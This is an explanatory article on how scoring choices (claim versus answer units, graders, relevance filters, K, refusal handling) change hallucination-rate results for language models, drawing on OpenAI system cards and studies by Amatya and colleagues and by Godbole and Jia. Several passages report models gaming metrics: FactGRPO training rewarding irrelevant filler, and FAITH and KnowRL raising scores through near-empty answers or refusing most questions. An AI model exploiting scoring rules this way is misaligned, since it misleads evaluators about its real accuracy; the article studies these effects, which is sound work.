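In December 2025 OpenAI measured gpt-5-thinking again to compare it with GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the same two measures, along with prompts typical of ChatGPT and a grading model with web access. Lyubimova reports the new figures on the news site AIgazine.

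| Model and date of test | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, August | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking, December | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the two tests, gpt-5-thinking became four times as accurate when scored by claims but about 50% worse when scored by answers. OpenAI's card does not explain these changes. It notes that comparison values come from the latest versions of earlier models and "may vary slightly", but a fourfold change is larger than that, and a model update would not normally move the two measures in opposite directions.

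A change in how the grader lists claims could explain the first column. In August, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.34 wrong claims per answer, out of 7.5. If a new grader found the same number of errors but split each answer into 31 claims, the rate would be 1.1%. The increase in answers with a major error would need another explanation, such as harder prompts or a lower threshold for calling an error major. OpenAI has not confirmed any of this. Whatever the cause, someone who compared GPT-5.2's 0.8% with gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% in the August card would conclude that GPT-5.2 made 82% fewer false claims, but the reduction in the December test was 27%.

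A Mashable article, reposted as Techboyis' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), gave "average" hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2, or 5.8% for GPT-5.2 with browsing. It didn't say whether these were percentages of claims or of answers. They are almost certainly percentages of answers, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) says that 87.3% of GPT-5.1's answers had no errors without search, which leaves 12.7% with at least one error. The announcement also says that claim-level rates are far lower, since most answers contain many claims. A reader who missed this difference could compare 10.9% for GPT-5.2 with 4.5% for GPT-5 and conclude that the newer model was more than twice as inaccurate.

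Even when the scoring unit stays the same, the ranking of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 depends on whether they can search. Without search, 12.7% of GPT-5.1's answers contain an error, compared with 16.8% of GPT-5's. With search, GPT-5 has the lower rate, at 7.3% compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's measures changed again in 2026. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records an announcement from May that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also used flagged conversations, but it reported how often an answer contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged, with no claim-level rate. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the first measure and significantly better on the second.

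These rates can't extend the series that began in August 2025, because the flagged conversations are meant to be especially difficult and "any error" is a stricter standard than "a major error". In its discussion of safety evaluations, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that scores from different cards are usually not directly comparable, because graders, datasets and other details change.

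The GPT-5.6 card also shows how much a scoring rule can change a ranking. HealthBench grades answers in health conversations against lists of criteria, so long answers have more chances to earn points. OpenAI now corrects for this by subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points for shorter answers. Before the correction, GPT-5.1 had the highest score of eight models (64.2) and GPT-5.6 Sol was seventh (55.6). After it, GPT-5.1 was last (50.9) and GPT-5.6 Sol was tied for second (57.0). GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 1,764. HealthBench tests more than factual accuracy, but anyone using F1@K also has to choose how much credit to give for length.

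### Five training methods on one test

The most complete evidence on how scoring choices affect results comes from Amatya and colleagues, who compared five methods of training the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Two of them, FLAME and FactAlign, train on stored answers that an automatic checker has ranked or labelled. The other three, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH, use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training and receives a reward for each. Amatya and colleagues then used VeriScore to score 490 biographies and 248 answers to other fact-seeking instructions.

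The table shows average precision before and after a language model filtered out claims that were irrelevant to the prompt.

| Method | Claims per biography | Biographies | Biographies, filtered | Instructions | Instructions, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
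| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

Only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's. One was FAITH's filtered precision on biographies, which reflects answers of about three words. The other was FactGRPO's filtered F1@20 on biographies, which rose by 1.7 points. The methods may still be useful, since Amatya and colleagues trained each one only once, on a small model, and in some cases for much less time than its developers had, with FactGRPO receiving about a tenth of its original training.

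**Relevance.** Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on instructions for the methods that produce long responses. VeriScore normally gives credit for any supported claim, whether or not it is relevant. When a model trained with FactGRPO was asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it had no information on him and then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. Both VeriScore and FactGRPO's reward gave credit for these claims, so training rewarded such filler. About two fifths of biographies contained some filler for every method that produced long responses, and for the untrained model.

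The filter also changed the ranking of the models. Among the models that write at length, the untrained one had the highest precision on biographies before filtering and the second lowest afterwards. FactGRPO fell from first to joint last on instructions. However, most of these differences between models could be due to chance, so the changes in ranking mainly reflect how close the scores were before filtering.

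**The choice of K.** Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims, which ranged from 5 to 29 for biographies depending on the group of models. On an earlier set of answers, raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1 from 0.44 to 0.33 for the same text. The six models ranked in the same order on biographies at every K. On instructions, only FactAlign and KnowRL changed places, by a margin of 0.001.

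Significance was less stable. Adding a second run of FactGRPO to the group raised the median for biographies from 20 to 23, and FactGRPO's one significant gain disappeared. Whether a method shows a significant gain can therefore depend on which other models the evaluator includes.

**Evidence.** The switch from web search to the subject's Wikipedia article, described earlier, lowered the untrained model's precision on biographies from 35.1% to 14.0%. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web search but above it with Wikipedia, and FactGRPO's lead was significant. This change in ranking is too large to dismiss as chance, unlike most of those caused by the relevance filter. It is still unclear which ranking is right, because neither source of evidence is fully reliable.

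**Repeated runs and new prompts.** When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's extractor twice on the same answers, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. In a separate test with SAFE, scoring one model twice on 64 prompts gave F1@100 scores 1.5 points apart. That is more than half the 2.7-point gain they measured for FactAlign's published model over its base on 190 prompts. The gain was statistically significant because they scored both models in a single session, which removes some of this noise. They also found that generating a new version of LongFact's prompts in 2026 shifted an unchanged model's scores by about 19 points.

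FAITH answered most instructions so briefly that VeriScore found no claims in the answers. Amatya and colleagues gave these answers a precision of zero, which put FAITH last, at 10.1%. Leaving them out of the average raises FAITH's precision to 78.1%, above the 62.4% of the highest-scoring method in the table. FActScore similarly averages only over the prompts that a model answers.

Excluding refusals had a similar effect on KnowRL's published model. On 500 short questions from SimpleQA, its reported accuracy was 5.7%, compared with 2.0% for the model it started from. But it declined 93% of the questions and answered two correctly, while the starting model declined 10% and answered nine correctly.

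### What the human audit adds

The human audit of VeriScore's verdicts on 300 claims also covered the relevance filter. Amatya and colleagues sampled the claims evenly across the methods and across the four combinations of supported or unsupported and relevant or irrelevant. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Some of VeriScore's "claims" are bare song titles.

In the audit, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. If those rates held for all biographies, the untrained model's precision would be about 57%, compared with the 35% that VeriScore measured. This estimate is rough because it uses only claims on which the annotators agreed and the sample was not representative. But it suggests that the error in a model's absolute score may be much larger than the differences between most of the methods.

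The relevance filter has the same bias. It prevents undeserved credit for filler, but it also removes some claims that deserve credit. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are upper limits, and the real drops may be only a little over half as large.

### Checkers with the same accuracy

A checker's average accuracy doesn't predict how it will affect scores. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested two GPT models and three small MiniCheck models as checkers on 11 collections of claims that people had compared with source documents. The two best, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had similar balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%.

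GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck often rejected different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both checkers rejected by the number that at least one rejected. This overlap was below 50% on five of 14 datasets, counting the four parts of one collection separately. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. For Bespoke-MiniCheck, the two percentages were nearly swapped. A developer looking for a model's typical mistakes would get quite different lists of claims from the two checkers.

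These differences also affect estimated error rates, and the all-correct rule magnifies them. The next table shows how far each checker's estimate of the remaining room for improvement was from the human estimate for summaries of media interviews. GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa had the same balanced accuracy on these summaries.

| Checker | Misjudgement by sentence | Misjudgement by summary |
|---|---|---|
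| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.3 points too low | 18.3 points too low |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 11.2 points too high | 21.2 points too high |

The two checkers are 23.5 points apart when counting sentences and 39.5 points apart when counting whole summaries. The gap widens because one mistaken verdict can change the result for a whole answer. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail 40% of answers that contain ten true claims. A lenient checker instead passes a flawed answer whenever it misses every error in it.

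Checker errors can change the ranking of models because they affect some models more than others. On summaries of news articles, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models and 0.8 points for large ones, which makes the small models look worse than they are. The checkers also tended to reject correct claims that paraphrased the source and to accept false claims that copied most of its wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims whose wording was closest to the source's. A model that copies the source's wording may therefore score better than an equally accurate one that paraphrases.

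Godbole and Jia tested whether automatic checkers show the same significant differences between pairs of models as human labels do. On eight datasets with at least six models, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of pairs on average and Bespoke-MiniCheck about 20%, either missing a difference that the human labels showed or reporting one that they did not. No checker ever rated a model significantly better when the human labels showed it to be significantly worse. Automatic checkers thus seem fairly safe for determining which of two models is better when the difference is large, but much less so for deciding whether two similar models really differ. The checkers in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

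### Which effects have researchers isolated?

Amatya and colleagues varied the evidence, the relevance filter and K separately on the same answers, so their results show the effect of each choice for these models. Godbole and Jia did the same for the checker, but mostly on single sentences with a document supplied, and didn't test how checkers behave when each claim needs its own web search. Amatya and colleagues swapped judges only for short answers. Replacing GPT-4o with an open model changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, but the two largest losses remained. In the comparison of five splitting prompts on identical biographies, the choice of prompt had little effect on average scores, while adding context to the claims had a much larger one.

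The effect of the rule for combining verdicts is the easiest to isolate, because an evaluator can apply several rules to the same set of verdicts. FAITH's rise from last to first and the HealthBench reversal both show this effect. OpenAI's August figures look similar but don't isolate it, because the measure for claims includes minor errors and the measure for answers does not. A cleaner comparison would report the share of answers with any error and the share of wrong claims, using the same models and grader for both.

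Dependence between claims is the least studied of these effects. No published comparison seems to have marked which false claims in ordinary answers depend on other false claims, rescored several models with each error counted once, and checked whether their ranking changed. In Min and colleagues' biographies, leaving out the claims they labelled "irrelevant" would raise ChatGPT's score by about six points, which gives some idea of how large the effect could be for one model.

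A change of that size could alter a ranking only if models differed in how many of their errors depend on others. Counting each error once is the same as dividing precision by the share of claims that don't rest on a false claim. Suppose one model has a precision of 60% and 10% of its claims rest on a false one, while another has a precision of 62% and 2% of its claims rest on a false one. The first would then score 67% and the second 63%, reversing their order. Models that elaborate on their mistakes would gain the most from this rule, but it isn't known which models those are.
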